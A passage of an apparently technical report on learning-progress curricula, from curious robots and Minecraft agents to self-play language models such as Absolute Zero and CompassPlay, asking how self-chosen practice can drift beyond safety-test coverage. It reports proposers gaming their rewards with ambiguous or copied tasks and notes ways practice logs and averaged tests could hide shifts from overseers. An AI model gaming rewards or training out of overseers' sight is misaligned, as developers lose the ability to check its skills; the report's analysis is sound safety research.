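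Nobody had programmed this sequence. However, Oudeyer and colleagues chose the boundaries between the phases themselves, and they describe only one run in detail. Other runs had a similar structure, but the number of phases varied a little and intermediate phases sometimes came in a different order. The experiment is good evidence that the rule produces a curriculum, but much weaker evidence of what that curriculum will be.

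The robot spent a long time biting and bashing at nothing, which no designer would have put in a training plan. This was harmless because the robot could do so little. It had no walking movement, so it could not leave the mat and bite something else. Oudeyer and colleagues describe no separate mechanism for detecting or avoiding harm. They also did not fully control what the robot learned from, since people walking past could set off the sensor for swinging objects.

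### Robots that choose goals

The AIBO chose actions that improved its predictions. Adrien Baranes and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer had a robot arm choose goals instead, in the experiments they describe in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*. Each goal was a point for the tip of the arm to reach, and the system measured competence by how close the tip came. It divided the space of goals into regions and took 70 per cent of its goals from regions where competence was changing, in proportion to the size of the change. Another 20 per cent were random points from the whole space. For the last 10 per cent, the system picked a region where competence was changing and set a goal near the point where the arm had done worst.

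The main simulated arm had 15 joints and could reach less than a ninth of the area in which it was free to set goals. It had to find this out by trying. At first it set goals near its resting position. Later, for a period, almost all its goals were out of reach, even though its rule for choosing goals was supposed to avoid impossible tasks.

This happened because of how the system had drawn its regions. Each large unreachable region included a sliver at the edge that the arm had already learned to reach, so the region began with a high average competence. As the arm tried and failed to reach goals elsewhere in the region, the average fell. The rule uses the absolute size of the change, so this fall led the system to choose more goals there. The arm went back to goals within reach only after the average had settled at a low level, and it then worked outwards from its resting position.

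Baranes and Oudeyer consider this detour useful because it helped the system separate the reachable area from the rest. It also shows that an agent can spend a lot of time failing if its groups of tasks mix possible and impossible ones. An arm does no harm when it misses a point in empty space, but a coding agent that fails at the same kind of server task a thousand times could do a lot of damage, and a falling success rate would keep it practising those tasks for a while.

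The gain over random choice depended on the size of the task space. When the arm could reach nearly all the possible goals, choosing them by progress made it learn faster and end up more accurate than choosing them at random. In a space about 100 times as large as the reachable area, random goals were nearly useless, and the progress rule was the only method that still learned efficiently. In even larger spaces, up to 900 times the reachable area, the rule did worse than moving the joints at random with no goals. Baranes and Oudeyer concluded that a human supervisor still had to set at least approximate limits to the task space for the method to work.

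The same two researchers also had a simulated four-legged robot learn to walk in every direction, and an arm learn to place the float of a fishing rod. *Active learning and artificial curiosity for fast lifelong learning of sensorimotor skills*, an overview of this line of work, reports a speed-up of orders of magnitude on such skills. Much of the speed-up probably comes from having goals at all. Robot arms with 15 or 30 joints learned more by pursuing randomly chosen goals than by making random movements, and learning improved further when the goals were chosen by progress.

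The order of practice matters more when tools are involved. In *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, Forestier, Portelas and colleagues (2017) placed a humanoid robot in front of two joysticks. The right joystick moved a robotic toy, which could push a tennis ball, which could set off a light and a sound. The robot chose one of 15 things to practise on, based on its progress at controlling each, and then picked a random goal for that thing. It could not influence eight of the 15, two of which moved on their own.

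The robots generally practised with their own hand first, then the left joystick, then the right one. They then discovered the toy and the ball, and some went on to the light and the sound. Each stage gave access to the next. A robot practising with the left joystick hit the right one by chance in 3.3 per cent of its attempts, and a robot practising with the right one moved the toy in 23 per cent. Robots that the researchers restricted to goals for the ball hardly ever moved it, because they never spent enough time on the joysticks. A developer who wants an agent to learn one difficult skill may therefore have good reason to let it practise many things that nobody asked for.

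Choosing by progress worked somewhat better than choosing at random. In the median run, the progress-driven robot moved the right joystick to 18 per cent of its possible positions, compared with 11 per cent with random choice. A hand-designed sequence did about as well overall as the progress rule. In a simulated version of the task, the rule's advantage over random choice disappeared when Forestier and colleagues removed the objects that the agent couldn't control.

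This last result suggests that the rule helps mainly by keeping the learner away from things it can't learn. If so, a developer with a carefully chosen pool of exercises would gain little from the rule, and a developer whose pool nobody has sorted would gain the most. An unsorted pool is also the most likely to contain tasks whose safety nobody has considered.

Small design decisions also changed what the robots practised, even though the learning-progress rule stayed the same. In the simulations, where a goal for the hand was only an end position, interest in the hand faded once the agent could move it well. In the experiment with the physical robot, a goal was a whole path through the air. The robot could learn most of the many possible paths about equally well, so it kept making progress with the hand for a very long time.

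The limits on the three physical robots were simple:

| Robot | Movements available | What it could choose among | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIBO on the playmat | Turning the head, bashing, crouching to bite | Settings of five numbers, each with a fixed range | No way to walk; two toys |
| Arm with eight joints, a physical version of the simulated one | Changes in joint position | Points in the view of an overhead camera | A cut-off for attempts that took too long |
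| Humanoid with joysticks | One arm with four joints and a hook | Movements, light or sound of 15 listed things | Other arm disabled; a red button placed out of reach |

None of these limits required the robot to measure harm, although two of the systems could have included such a measure. Baranes and Oudeyer defined competence so that it could include respect for constraints, such as a limit on energy, but left constraints out of the arm experiment for clarity. Forestier and colleagues mention goals such as making a ball follow a target without getting too close to walls or holes, but the goals in their experiments specified only what should happen to each object. A person had removed the dangerous options beforehand, which is much easier to do for an arm bolted in front of two joysticks than for a program with access to a company's servers.

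### A curriculum in Minecraft

Simulated agents can't break anything real, so researchers can give them many more tasks. In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) used Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and turn them into tools. They asked an agent for one item at a time from a list of 107 and gave it five minutes to get it. Some items, such as dirt, lie on the surface, while others, such as diamonds, are rare and require a series of earlier tools.

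The system kept two running averages of the agent's success on each item, one quicker to respond to new results than the other, and measured learning progress as the gap between them. It gave extra weight to items with low success rates, then devoted 90 per cent of practice to roughly the fifth of items with the most progress.

Kanitscheider and colleagues explain that they selected items by learning progress rather than medium difficulty because an agent's success rate can stay at a medium level even when it has nothing left to learn. For example, if an agent can collect jungle wood only when it starts in a jungle, and it starts there a fifth of the time, its success rate will level off at 20 per cent. A rule that selects items with medium success rates would keep selecting jungle wood, whereas the progress rule would drop it.

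Kanitscheider and colleagues compared an agent that practised all items equally with one that followed learning progress. The first learned to get 17 items and the second learned 82, but the second also received a bonus for obtaining items it had not yet mastered, whether or not they were the items requested. An agent that practised equally with the same kind of bonus learned about 70, so following learning progress accounts for roughly 12 of the extra 65 items. The researchers counted an item as learned at a success rate of just 5 per cent, and they show one run of each method because a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors.

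The agent practiced tasks in an order that followed the game's structure quite closely. It mastered surface items and stone tools, then iron items and devices made with redstone (a material that works like electrical wiring), and finally half of the golden items and a few diamond items. Anyone who knew the game could have predicted most of this. When tasks build on each other in a known way, a developer can probably foresee roughly what a progress-driven agent will practice next and write the tests in advance.

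A variant that counted only improvements was less predictable. It learned 79 items at its best, but it repeatedly lost a large share of them. Suppose such an agent gets slightly better at finding saplings. The rule gives it more sapling tasks, so it spends more time on the surface, improves at other surface items, and gets more of those tasks too. It stops going underground and almost completely forgets how to get the items there. Only 24 of the 107 items are on the surface, so the number of items it can obtain drops sharply. After another 1,000 to 2,000 training updates, the rule detects progress underground again, and the agent quickly recovers the lost skills.

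Counting losses as well as gains prevented these cycles, and the agent needed only occasional practice to keep its old skills. The cycles show that a small chance improvement can grow into a large and lasting change in what an agent practises. They also complicate safety testing, because an agent tested during a surface phase would seem unable to do things that it could soon do again.

The designers fixed the list of items before training began, so the agent could only change how much it practised each one. Accidents had no lasting effects. If the agent drowned or fell into lava, the episode ended and the agent started again in a new world.

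### Learnable tasks that nobody wanted

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea behind the silverware-rearranging thought experiment in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They treated 15 tasks from the game as interesting and added 90 that they considered boring, such as collecting two pieces of wood, or three, and so on up to ten. They also added 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. All methods trained for the same number of steps, and the table gives the median of ten runs.

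| How the agent's tasks were chosen | Tasks learned, out of 105 learnable | Interesting tasks learned, out of 15 | Average success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks equally | 4 | 3 | 0.10 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 0.52 |
| Learning progress with a filter for interest | 82 | 14 | 0.78 |

Choosing tasks by learning progress worked far better than practising all tasks equally, mostly because it ignored tasks the agent could not learn. But it also gave a boring task more practice whenever the agent's success on it changed, even if the task was nearly the same as one the agent was already working on. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-3, a language model, to filter out boring tasks. They gave it some examples and a description of what the agent could already do, and used it to predict which tasks a person would find interesting to learn next. The boring tasks then lost nearly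 all their weight in the choice of what to practise. The agent learned almost as well with these predictions as with an idealised judge that the researchers had built for comparison.

This result is the closest thing to direct evidence that the learning-progress rule departs from its designers' wishes. The designers cared about how interesting the tasks were, but the success rates didn't show this and the rule didn't account for it. The success rates don't show safety coverage either. But Zhang and colleagues measured interest, not safety, and there are reasons not to use one as a proxy for the other.

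One reason is the make-up of the pool, in which the researchers had deliberately put six boring tasks for every interesting one. An agent that picked evenly among the learnable tasks would also have spent six sevenths of its practice on boring ones. The result shows that the rule doesn't take interest into account, not that it favors boring tasks. By analogy, a rule that doesn't take coverage into account would do the most damage in a pool that already consisted mainly of thinly covered tasks.

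The departure is also, if anything, reassuring, because a safety test for collecting one piece of wood would presumably apply to collecting nine. The filter moved practice towards tasks that differed more from what the agent had already done, so a filter like this could conceivably make the agent more capable while safety tests cover less of what it practises.

The experiment supports correcting the rule with an outside judgement. The filtered agent hardly practised the boring tasks, but subtracting the medians suggests that it learned about 68 of them, compared with 46 for the unfiltered agent. The correction did little harm here because an agent that can reliably collect wood once can usually do it again. Thinly covered tasks may not be so similar to any well-covered ones. If a developer filtered out database migrations, for example, the agent might never learn to do them.

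Zhang and colleagues found the same ranking of methods in BabyAI, a grid world where the agent follows sequences of up to five instructions. Out of 1,364 tasks, the agent learned one with equal practice, four with learning progress and eight with the filter. In their simulated kitchen, where the number of possible tasks is unlimited, the figures were zero, two and 13. The kitchen comparison is slightly different because the agent that learned two tasks used learning progress to choose from randomly generated tasks, most of which were too hard, while the agent that learned 13 chose from tasks proposed by GPT-4. The source of the tasks mattered more here than the rule for choosing among them, so a developer who wants to predict what such an agent will practice has to examine the model that proposes the tasks.

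### A language model that predicts its own progress

MAGELLAN, a method by Gaven and colleagues, is closer to this report's subject because the learner is a language model. The model, Flan-T5, has 248 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. It acts in a text-only world called Little-Zoo. At each step it reads a goal, a list of the objects present and what it is holding, then picks one of eight actions.

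Each goal is to grasp or grow something. Growing a lion takes at least ten actions. The agent has to fetch water, water a seed, feed the grown plant to a baby cow, and feed the grown cow to a baby lion. Each goal comes with a set of objects, and most sets make the goal impossible. For example, the lion can't grow if there is no water, a desk can't grow at all, and the agent can't grasp a rabbit that isn't there.

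Gaven and colleagues drew 25,000 goals from nearly 20 million possible ones. Of the 25,000, 80 per cent were impossible and 16 per cent involved only grasping. Another 3.2 per cent involved growing plants, 0.7 per cent growing herbivores, and 0.1 per cent growing carnivores. An agent that chose goals at random would try to grow a carnivore about 500 times in a run of 500,000 episodes.

With so many goals, regularly testing the agent on every one would take far too long. Updating a goal's success rate only when the agent practices that goal is faster, but it misses the effect of that practice on other goals. Researchers can avoid the problem by sorting goals into groups by hand, provided that they know the right groups.

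MAGELLAN predicts success with a separately trained version of the agent's own language model. Given a goal and its objects, this predictor outputs the probability that the agent would succeed. MAGELLAN trains the predictor on the results of the agent's last 5,000 episodes and keeps copies of earlier versions. To estimate absolute learning progress on a goal, it compares the current prediction with the one from the oldest stored copy. The predictor represents goals with similar meanings in similar ways, so a success at growing a carrot also raises its prediction for growing a tomato.

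Gaven and colleagues ran each method eight times. MAGELLAN's agent reached at least 90 per cent success in every category of possible goals, and no other method did this without hand-made groups of goals. An agent that tracked each goal separately never mastered the carnivore goals. An agent that used hand-made groups learned faster than MAGELLAN's, but the researchers had given it the correct categories and put all the impossible goals in one group, so it could dismiss them together.

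The carnivore goals matter most for the question of shift. They made up only a thousandth of the pool, but the rule still led the agent to master them after it had learned grasping, plants and herbivores. A developer who wrote safety tests in proportion to how common each kind of goal was would have almost entirely missed them. However, the researchers had made the hardest goals the rarest in Little-Zoo. A pool of real tasks could contain many hard tasks that are common and well tested.

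### Goals that the agent has never tried

The agent that tracked each goal separately mostly returned to goals it had already tried, and it stayed with one category for a long time before moving to another. MAGELLAN's agent began to choose herbivore goals soon after starting on plants. As it got better at growing plants, the predictor raised its estimates for herbivores too, because the goal descriptions are similar. The difference between the old and new estimates counted as progress, so the agent could select a herbivore goal it had never attempted.

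Predicting progress from a task's meaning weakens a safeguard that the earlier systems had more or less by accident. An agent that relies only on measured results has to try a task, by chance or through random picks, before it can start to practise it heavily, so a developer who reads the practice log gets some warning. If the agent instead predicts progress from meaning, it may already be choosing a kind of task before anything about it appears in the log. For example, a coding agent that was improving at reading access logs might move straight on to editing access rules because the two tasks have similar descriptions.

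On the other hand, the predictor could give a better warning than the log. A developer could run it on a list of sensitive tasks before the agent had tried any of them, and see where predicted progress was rising. Gaven and colleagues didn't test this use, but their results suggest that the predictor would be less reliable for some kinds of task than for others. On goals outside the training set, the average gap between predicted and actual success was 0.01 for grasping, 0.05 for plants and 0.08 for herbivores, but 0.30 for carnivores, where the predictor tended to overestimate how well the agent would do. The agent had learned carnivore goals last, and a developer would most need accurate predictions for goals of that kind.

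Gaven and colleagues also tested what happens when the pool of goals changes. They stopped one training run every 50,000 episodes, ten times in all. Each time, they replaced every goal with one the agent had not seen, then continued training for another 50,000 episodes with each of the four methods.

The results depended on when the change came. After the first 50,000 episodes, the agent had mastered grasping and plants and was making no progress on anything. MAGELLAN therefore had no current progress to generalise from, and the method with hand-made groups was quicker to find new goals on which the agent could improve. After 150,000 episodes, the agent was in the middle of learning to grow carnivores. MAGELLAN treated the new carnivore goals as similar to the old ones and did about as well as the method with hand-made groups. With random choice or separate tracking, a change later in training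 lowered the agent's success rate, which did not recover within the 50,000 episodes.

So replacing the exercises might not change what such an agent practises. If a developer removed worrying tasks but left others with a similar meaning, the agent would probably resume the same kind of practice almost at once. The test doesn't show how the method handles a new kind of task, because all the replacements came from the same categories as the originals.

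Little-Zoo is also a very closed world. The researchers decided which objects existed, which actions were possible and what counted as success, and the agent could choose goals but not invent them. Gaven and colleagues note that they used only small language models and carefully controlled environments, and they "do not recommend generalizing our findings to real-world open-ended learning settings". But they name computer code as a particularly promising area for the method. Applying it there would mean moving from a world with eight possible actions to one where an agent may be able to run almost any command.

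## Learnability scores in language-model training

To track learning progress, the people training a language model must repeatedly measure how well it does on each kind of task, and each measurement requires the model to generate many long answers. Several research groups use less computation by calculating a learnability score from the model's current success rate, usually written p, and giving the most practice to tasks that the model solves only some of the time. Choosing tasks by this score often gives the same selection as choosing them by learning progress, but for some tasks the two measures give completely different results.

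### A score from one success rate

*Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) builds its score from numbers that reinforcement learning already produces. In GRPO, a common training method, the model answers the same problem several times. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, and the larger the advantage in either direction, the more the weights change. Chen and colleagues therefore use the average absolute value of the advantage to estimate how much the model stands to learn.

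Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. The average reward is then p, and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Correct answers occur with probability p and have an advantage of (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)). Wrong answers occur with probability 1 − p and have an advantage of −p/√(p(1 − p)). The average absolute advantage is therefore

[p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p] / √(p(1 − p)) = 2√(p(1 − p))

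The score is zero if the model always succeeds or always fails, because all its answers then earn the same reward and training has no differences to learn from. Its maximum is 1, when p is 0.5. The score takes almost no computation, but it only estimates how far the weights will move and doesn't show whether the direction is useful.

Self-Evolving Curriculum uses the score to choose among categories of problem, such as difficulty levels:

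1. Give every category a value Q, starting at zero.
2. Draw categories at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/τ), and pick problems evenly within them. The temperature τ sets how strongly the draw favours high values.
3. Train the model on these problems and average the absolute advantages in each category.
4. Move each practised category's Q part of the way towards its new average, then repeat.

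Each problem is scored from its own group of answers, and the scores are then averaged across the category. If a model always solves half the problems in a category and never solves the other half, the category scores zero, even though the model's success rate in it is 50 per cent. The robot arm that wasted practice on regions of mostly unreachable goals lacked this protection.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on puzzles and mathematics with the 3-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen2.5. They trained on the three easiest levels of each puzzle and also tested on a harder one. At the harder level, the smaller model's accuracy was 54 per cent in a number game called Countdown, compared with 48 per cent when it trained on randomly chosen problems. It was 35 per cent instead of 29 in logic puzzles, and 38 instead of 31 in puzzles about finding a rule.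 The larger model did better than with random choice only on the logic puzzles, and slightly worse on the other two. In a 2024 mathematics competition, the smaller model's score rose from 7.5 to 10 per cent, a gain of less than one problem out of 30.

The method ordered problems much like the curricula of progress-driven agents. It started with problems at or below the pool's average difficulty and gradually moved to harder ones. It also chose harder problems for the larger model. As the model improves, its success rate on easy problems passes 50 per cent and their score falls, while the score of harder problems rises. When Chen and colleagues mixed all three kinds of puzzle, accuracy on hard Countdown problems collapsed partway through training with randomly chosen problems, and the score-based curriculum prevented this.

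*DUMP* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) arrives at the same score for choosing among sources of training data. It adds a bonus of √(2 ln(N + 1)/(n + 1)) for a source that has supplied n of the N problems practised so far. After 10,000 problems, a source that has supplied 100 gets a bonus of 0.43, and one that has supplied 5,000 gets 0.06. If their scores before the bonus are equal, the method's default temperature makes the neglected source about 39 times as likely to be chosen. This preference is temporary, because the bonus shrinks as the model practises on that source. But if safety tests also neglect the source, the bonus leads the model to train on material the tests don't cover well, whether or not it is making progress there.

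### Absolute Zero's proposer

Both of these methods choose from problems that somebody else has supplied. In the system described by Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, one language model also writes the problems. It plays two roles, a proposer that invents tasks and a solver that attempts them. The loop has five steps:

1. The proposer reads a few of its earlier tasks and writes a different one, usually a short Python program with an input.
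2. Python runs the program. The system rejects it if it fails, uses a package on a list of forbidden ones, or gives different outputs in two runs.
3. The solver receives part of the task and has to work out the rest. It may have to predict the output, find an input that gives a stated output, or write a program that fits several examples.
4. The solver tries several times, and Python checks its answers. The share of correct answers is p.
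5. The proposer earns 1 − p, or nothing if p is 0 or 1. The solver earns 1 for each correct answer, and training updates the model on both roles.

Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a program that returns its own input. Training without any tasks written by people then raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average on six mathematics tests from 23.9 to 39.1 per cent, and its average on three coding tests from 56.6 to 61.6 per cent.

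The stated aim is to "propose tasks that maximize its own learning progress". However, the reward depends only on the current success rate and does not compare two points in time. The same is true of the rewards in several similar systems that Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) list together in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*. One of these, R-Zero, uses 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, minus a penalty for repeated questions.

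| Success rate p | Self-Evolving Curriculum, 2√(p(1 − p)) | Absolute Zero, 1 − p | R-Zero, before the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Self-Evolving Curriculum treats a task that the model solves 10% of the time the same as one that it solves 90% of the time. Absolute Zero gives the first task nine times as much reward as the second. Its formula gives the most reward to the hardest task that the solver still sometimes solves, although Zhao and colleagues write that tasks of moderate difficulty get the most.

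The preference for hard tasks is weaker in practice because the solver has only a few attempts. If a task has a true success rate of 10 per cent, the solver has a 43 per cent chance of failing all eight attempts, and the proposer then receives no reward. The average reward for a task with true success rate p is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸. This is 0.47 for the 10 per cent task, slightly less than for a task that the solver gets right half the time. The average reward is highest when the true success rate is about 26 per cent. More attempts would move that point closer to zero, so a developer who used more attempts to measure difficulty more accurately would also train the proposer to favour harder tasks.

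The reward affects what tasks the proposer writes later, but the solver practises on every valid task in the current batch, including those that earned the proposer no reward.

### When nothing can be learned

Suppose the test for a database migration passes or fails at random because the test server is overloaded half the time. The agent's success rate is 50 per cent whatever it does. Its learning progress is zero, apart from sampling error, so a learning-progress rule would drop the task. Self-Evolving Curriculum, however, would give the task the highest possible score, and Absolute Zero's formula would give it 0.5 indefinitely. This is the noisy-television problem, which learning progress was meant to address. With this kind of noise, every advantage is as large as it would be for the most learnable task, although Wang and colleagues suggest that a task too noisy to learn from may produce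 small advantages.

In a simple model of learning, the success rate p rises along an S-shaped curve, and the speed of improvement is k × p(1 − p), where k is how quickly the language model learns that kind of task. The shortcut is reasonable if k is the same for every task, because improvement is then fastest at p = 0.5 and Self-Evolving Curriculum's score ranks the tasks correctly. But the score leaves out k, so it can be high even when k is zero, as it is for the overloaded server.

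Success can also level off on a task that isn't random. Both formulas would keep giving 0.8 to the Minecraft agent's jungle-wood task, where success stays at 20 per cent. If a model starts to forget an old skill and its success rate slips from 95 to 85 per cent, Self-Evolving Curriculum's score rises from 0.44 to 0.71, so the skill gets more practice. Absolute Zero's reward rises only from 0.05 to 0.15. A skill the model has completely lost scores zero under both formulas, so neither would bring it back.

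These differences affect how far practice shifts towards tasks with thin safety coverage. In the earlier invented example with four groups of tasks, choosing practice by learning progress lowered average coverage from 0.60 to 0.42. If practice were proportional to the learnability score, and every task in a group had the same success rate, the average would be 0.56 with Self-Evolving Curriculum's formula and 0.45 with Absolute Zero's. Self-Evolving Curriculum's formula lowers coverage less because it still gives a fair amount of practice to the mastered group, which has the best coverage.

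Absolute Zero test-runs each program twice to keep out random ones, mainly because their answers are hard to check. This catches nearly every program that prints a random number between one and a million, but the solver could hardly ever get those right anyway. The check is weakest against programs that print heads or tails at random, because they give the same output twice half the time.

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of removing this kind of check. Their solver had to predict the output of Python programs, which the starting model did correctly about 14 per cent of the time. With the check in place, accuracy rose to between 67 and 71 per cent in all three runs. Without it, accuracy fell below 1 per cent in all four runs, including two that rewarded the solver for matching the programs' real outputs. In those two runs, the proposer had filled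 the pool with programs whose output depended on incidental details, such as how Python ordered items internally or displayed decimals. When the researchers repeated the two runs in a small programming language that can't produce ambiguous outputs, accuracy stayed near its starting level.

These experiments are the closest evidence on the coin-flip problem, but the case is slightly different. The proposer's reward was 1 − p even when p was zero, so it was highest for programs that the solver never got right. Absolute Zero gives no reward for those programs.

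Pu and colleagues also let some of the faulty programs through in runs that rewarded the solver for giving consistent answers. When 40 per cent got through, accuracy on the practised task had already collapsed, but average accuracy over a wider mix of tests was still near its starting level. An average over many safety tests could similarly hide damage in one area.

Some researchers have tried to return to measuring improvement. In *ACTOR-CURATOR*, Gu, Light and colleagues (2026) train a second network to choose problems from a fixed bank, and reward it for the improvement that follows each update to the model. They estimate the improvement by checking whether the updated model has become more likely to give the answers that earned above-average rewards. Their method beat the strongest alternative by about 29 per cent on the 2024 mathematics competition and about 31 per cent on the rule-finding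 puzzles. But the estimate reuses the rewards from practice. If those rewards were random, the update would still make whichever answers happened to be rewarded more likely, and this would probably look like improvement. A fresh set of attempts would expose the mistake, but would require the extra computation that learnability scores are meant to avoid.

### What proposers write

Absolute Zero's tasks get harder as training proceeds, though that doesn't necessarily make them better. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, collected 800 questions from different points in training and gave them to both the trained model and the original model. Both solved fewer of the later questions. When Chae and colleagues replaced the proposer's reward with one that peaks at p = 0.5, final accuracy fell by 2 per cent, which suggests that the formula's exact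 shape matters less than one might expect from the table.

The tasks also tend to become more alike. According to Yu, Liang and colleagues, a model that writes its own challenges drifts towards familiar kinds of task because its underlying knowledge stays the same. To counter this, they show the proposer up to five examples from a small collection of human-written questions and mix those questions into the solver's practice. When the collection was about 5 per cent of a large public dataset, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7 per cent on nine tests, compared with 53.7 per cent after training with R-Zero.

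Training questions can look more varied than they are. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes two forms of what it calls "diversity illusion". In one, the questions within each batch vary, but later batches return to the same material. In the other, the wording varies, but the questions require the same reasoning skill. A developer who checked a practice log for new words or topics could therefore conclude that the training distribution had shifted a lot when it had hardly changed. It also seems possible to miss a real difference, since two requests to tidy a folder may look alike even though only one requires deleting files.

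Third, a task can look hard because it makes no sense. In chess or Go, the rules determine which positions are legal. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) points out that in language, nothing outside the model confirms that a question is difficult, so a proposer can earn its reward without having learned what makes a question hard. A solver will often fail a question that has a missing fact or a wrong answer key, but if it sometimes guesses the expected answer, the question can earn the proposer as much reward as a good one.

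*Skill Self-Play* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by rewarding the proposer only for valid tasks. The reward for a valid task is 1 − 2|p − 0.5|. The proposer usually works from a "skill", a package of instructions and examples for one type of task, together with programs that check whether a new task is well formed. The solver then attempts the task several times, and its most common answer must match the proposer's. In tests with several open models, the method improved results by up to 42.9 percentage points on software tool use and up to 12 on logic puzzles.

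The matching requirement probably makes the curriculum more cautious, because it rejects any task on which the solver's most common answer is wrong. It doesn't fully solve the coin-flip problem, because when the solver guesses between two possible answers, its more common guess will match an arbitrary answer key up to half the time. A valid task can also be unsafe, such as a well-formed request to delete every backup on a server.

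Huang and colleagues also reserve part of the practice for tasks that the proposer writes without a skill, and the system turns useful new patterns into further skills. These tasks skip the checks that come with a skill, so new kinds of task enter the curriculum with the least checking. This would be a natural place for a developer to add a safety review.

### Rewarding a useful direction

*CompassPlay* (2026) addresses a weakness in the original shortcut, which is that a solver can learn very different things from two tasks with the same success rate. It rewards the proposer for tasks that would move the solver's weights in a direction that also helps on a set of reference problems. The method compares the gradient for the proposed task with the gradient for the reference problems, where a gradient is the list of small weight changes that would most reduce the solver's error. The reward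 is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. The solver must still get the task right sometimes but not always.

The reference set for coding practice was just 32 mathematics problems, which the proposer never saw. Compared with Absolute Zero's reward, the new one raised average accuracy by 1.5 percentage points in coding and 2.7 in mathematics, over three runs of each. The mathematics results varied by about as much as the gain, so that gain is uncertain. A run that gave the proposer no reward scored 48.0 per cent in mathematics, slightly above Absolute Zero's 47.7, but about two points below it in coding. It was only a single run, but it suggests that much of the benefit of self-play comes from solving the tasks rather than from how the proposer is rewarded.

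The same paper compares this approach with SOAR, an earlier method that measures learning progress directly. SOAR trains a temporary copy of the solver on a group of proposed tasks and rewards the proposer for the copy's improvement on reference problems. The comparison used a rebuilt version of SOAR, which took 109 hours of processor time for 20 steps, while CompassPlay took 95 hours for 200 steps. The computation needed to measure learning progress directly helps explain why learnability scores are so common.

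Even a reward for the right gradient direction can encourage copying. In a second experiment, the proposer wrote mathematical statements for the solver to prove, starting from a theorem the solver had already proved. That theorem was also the reference, so the surest way to match its gradient was to copy it. After 75 rounds, 96 per cent of the eligible statements were close copies. The copying almost disappeared once the reward also depended on how much the wording differed from the original.

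Safety depends on the choice of reference problems. If they are all mathematics problems, a task that improves the model's mathematics but weakens its caution still earns its full reward. A developer could add examples of safe behaviour to the reference set, so that a task would earn less if learning it made the model do worse on them. CompassPlay's experiments didn't test this, and it would protect only the kinds of safe behaviour the developer thought to include.

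### Familiar ground

These findings suggest that proposers mostly stay close to what they know and write harder versions of it. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* offers further evidence. A model trained by Absolute Zero did better than the original model when each had only a few attempts at a problem, but with many attempts the original did at least as well. Training had mostly made the model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. The researchers tested only models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, so the same may not hold for much larger ones.

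Larger models also tend to write particular kinds of question. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, asked several models to write 1,000 training questions each without any examples. The questions differed markedly from model to model, apparently because of differences in the models' original training data. The researchers measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct kinds of question in a set. DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 11.1, while Claude Opus 4.7 and a version of Kimi K2 scored lower. The best of four ways of supplying human-written examples raised the score to 29.1. The models were prompted but not trained during the experiment, so it doesn't show how a proposer's questions would change with training.

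This weakens the claim that self-chosen practice will take a model far from its developers' plans, at least for current self-play methods. But safety training may not cover all the material a model is familiar with. A model may have read thousands of pages about managing servers without being trained on when to leave a backup alone. Remedies that broaden the tasks also make the model less likely to stick to familiar material, and a developer who adds them to improve reasoning may not think of this as a safety decision.

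At least two large developers have published research on such methods. Skill Self-Play comes from an Alibaba team that works on applications of the company's Qwen models, and the method that adds human-written examples to R-Zero comes from Tencent AI Lab. Both teams experimented on open models. Their papers are evidence of serious interest, but not that either company lets its released models choose their own training tasks.

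### Models that choose their own goals

A language model might be curious without special training, because it learned from so much text by curious people. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a game about brewing potions. On each turn, the player picks one of six potions and guesses its recipe, which has two or four ingredients in a fixed order. Knowing some recipes helps the player work out others. After a short practice round, the player has 144 turns to use on any of the potions, then takes a surprise test on all six and two new ones.

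The researchers compared 175 people from an earlier study with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments. Each model played 50 times. Its weights didn't change, but it could read the record of its earlier turns. Nobody told the players about the test or paid them for learning recipes, so any effort to learn the recipes was largely voluntary.

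People typically worked out one recipe after another and then went back over those they knew. They brewed the right potion on 40 per cent of their free turns and got 64 per cent right when tested on the six original potions. GPT-5 and Qwen3 did better than people during the free turns, but their scores dropped sharply in the test because they tended to find one recipe that worked and keep using it. Claude did poorly throughout. GPT-5, Claude and Qwen3 all chose the easier potions more often than people did. Centaur did not share that preference on average. It switched potions more often than people did but learned less.

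Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. It knew nearly all the recipes in the test and cycled through the potions much as people do, although its runs varied less than people's did. Asking models to reason step by step narrowed the gap between practice and test performance for GPT-5 and Qwen3 but did not make their choice of goals much more human. Telling GPT-5 and Gemini to act like the human participants had little effect overall. Most of the differences between models and people remained when the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves or invented words, and most models also differed from people in a separate task.

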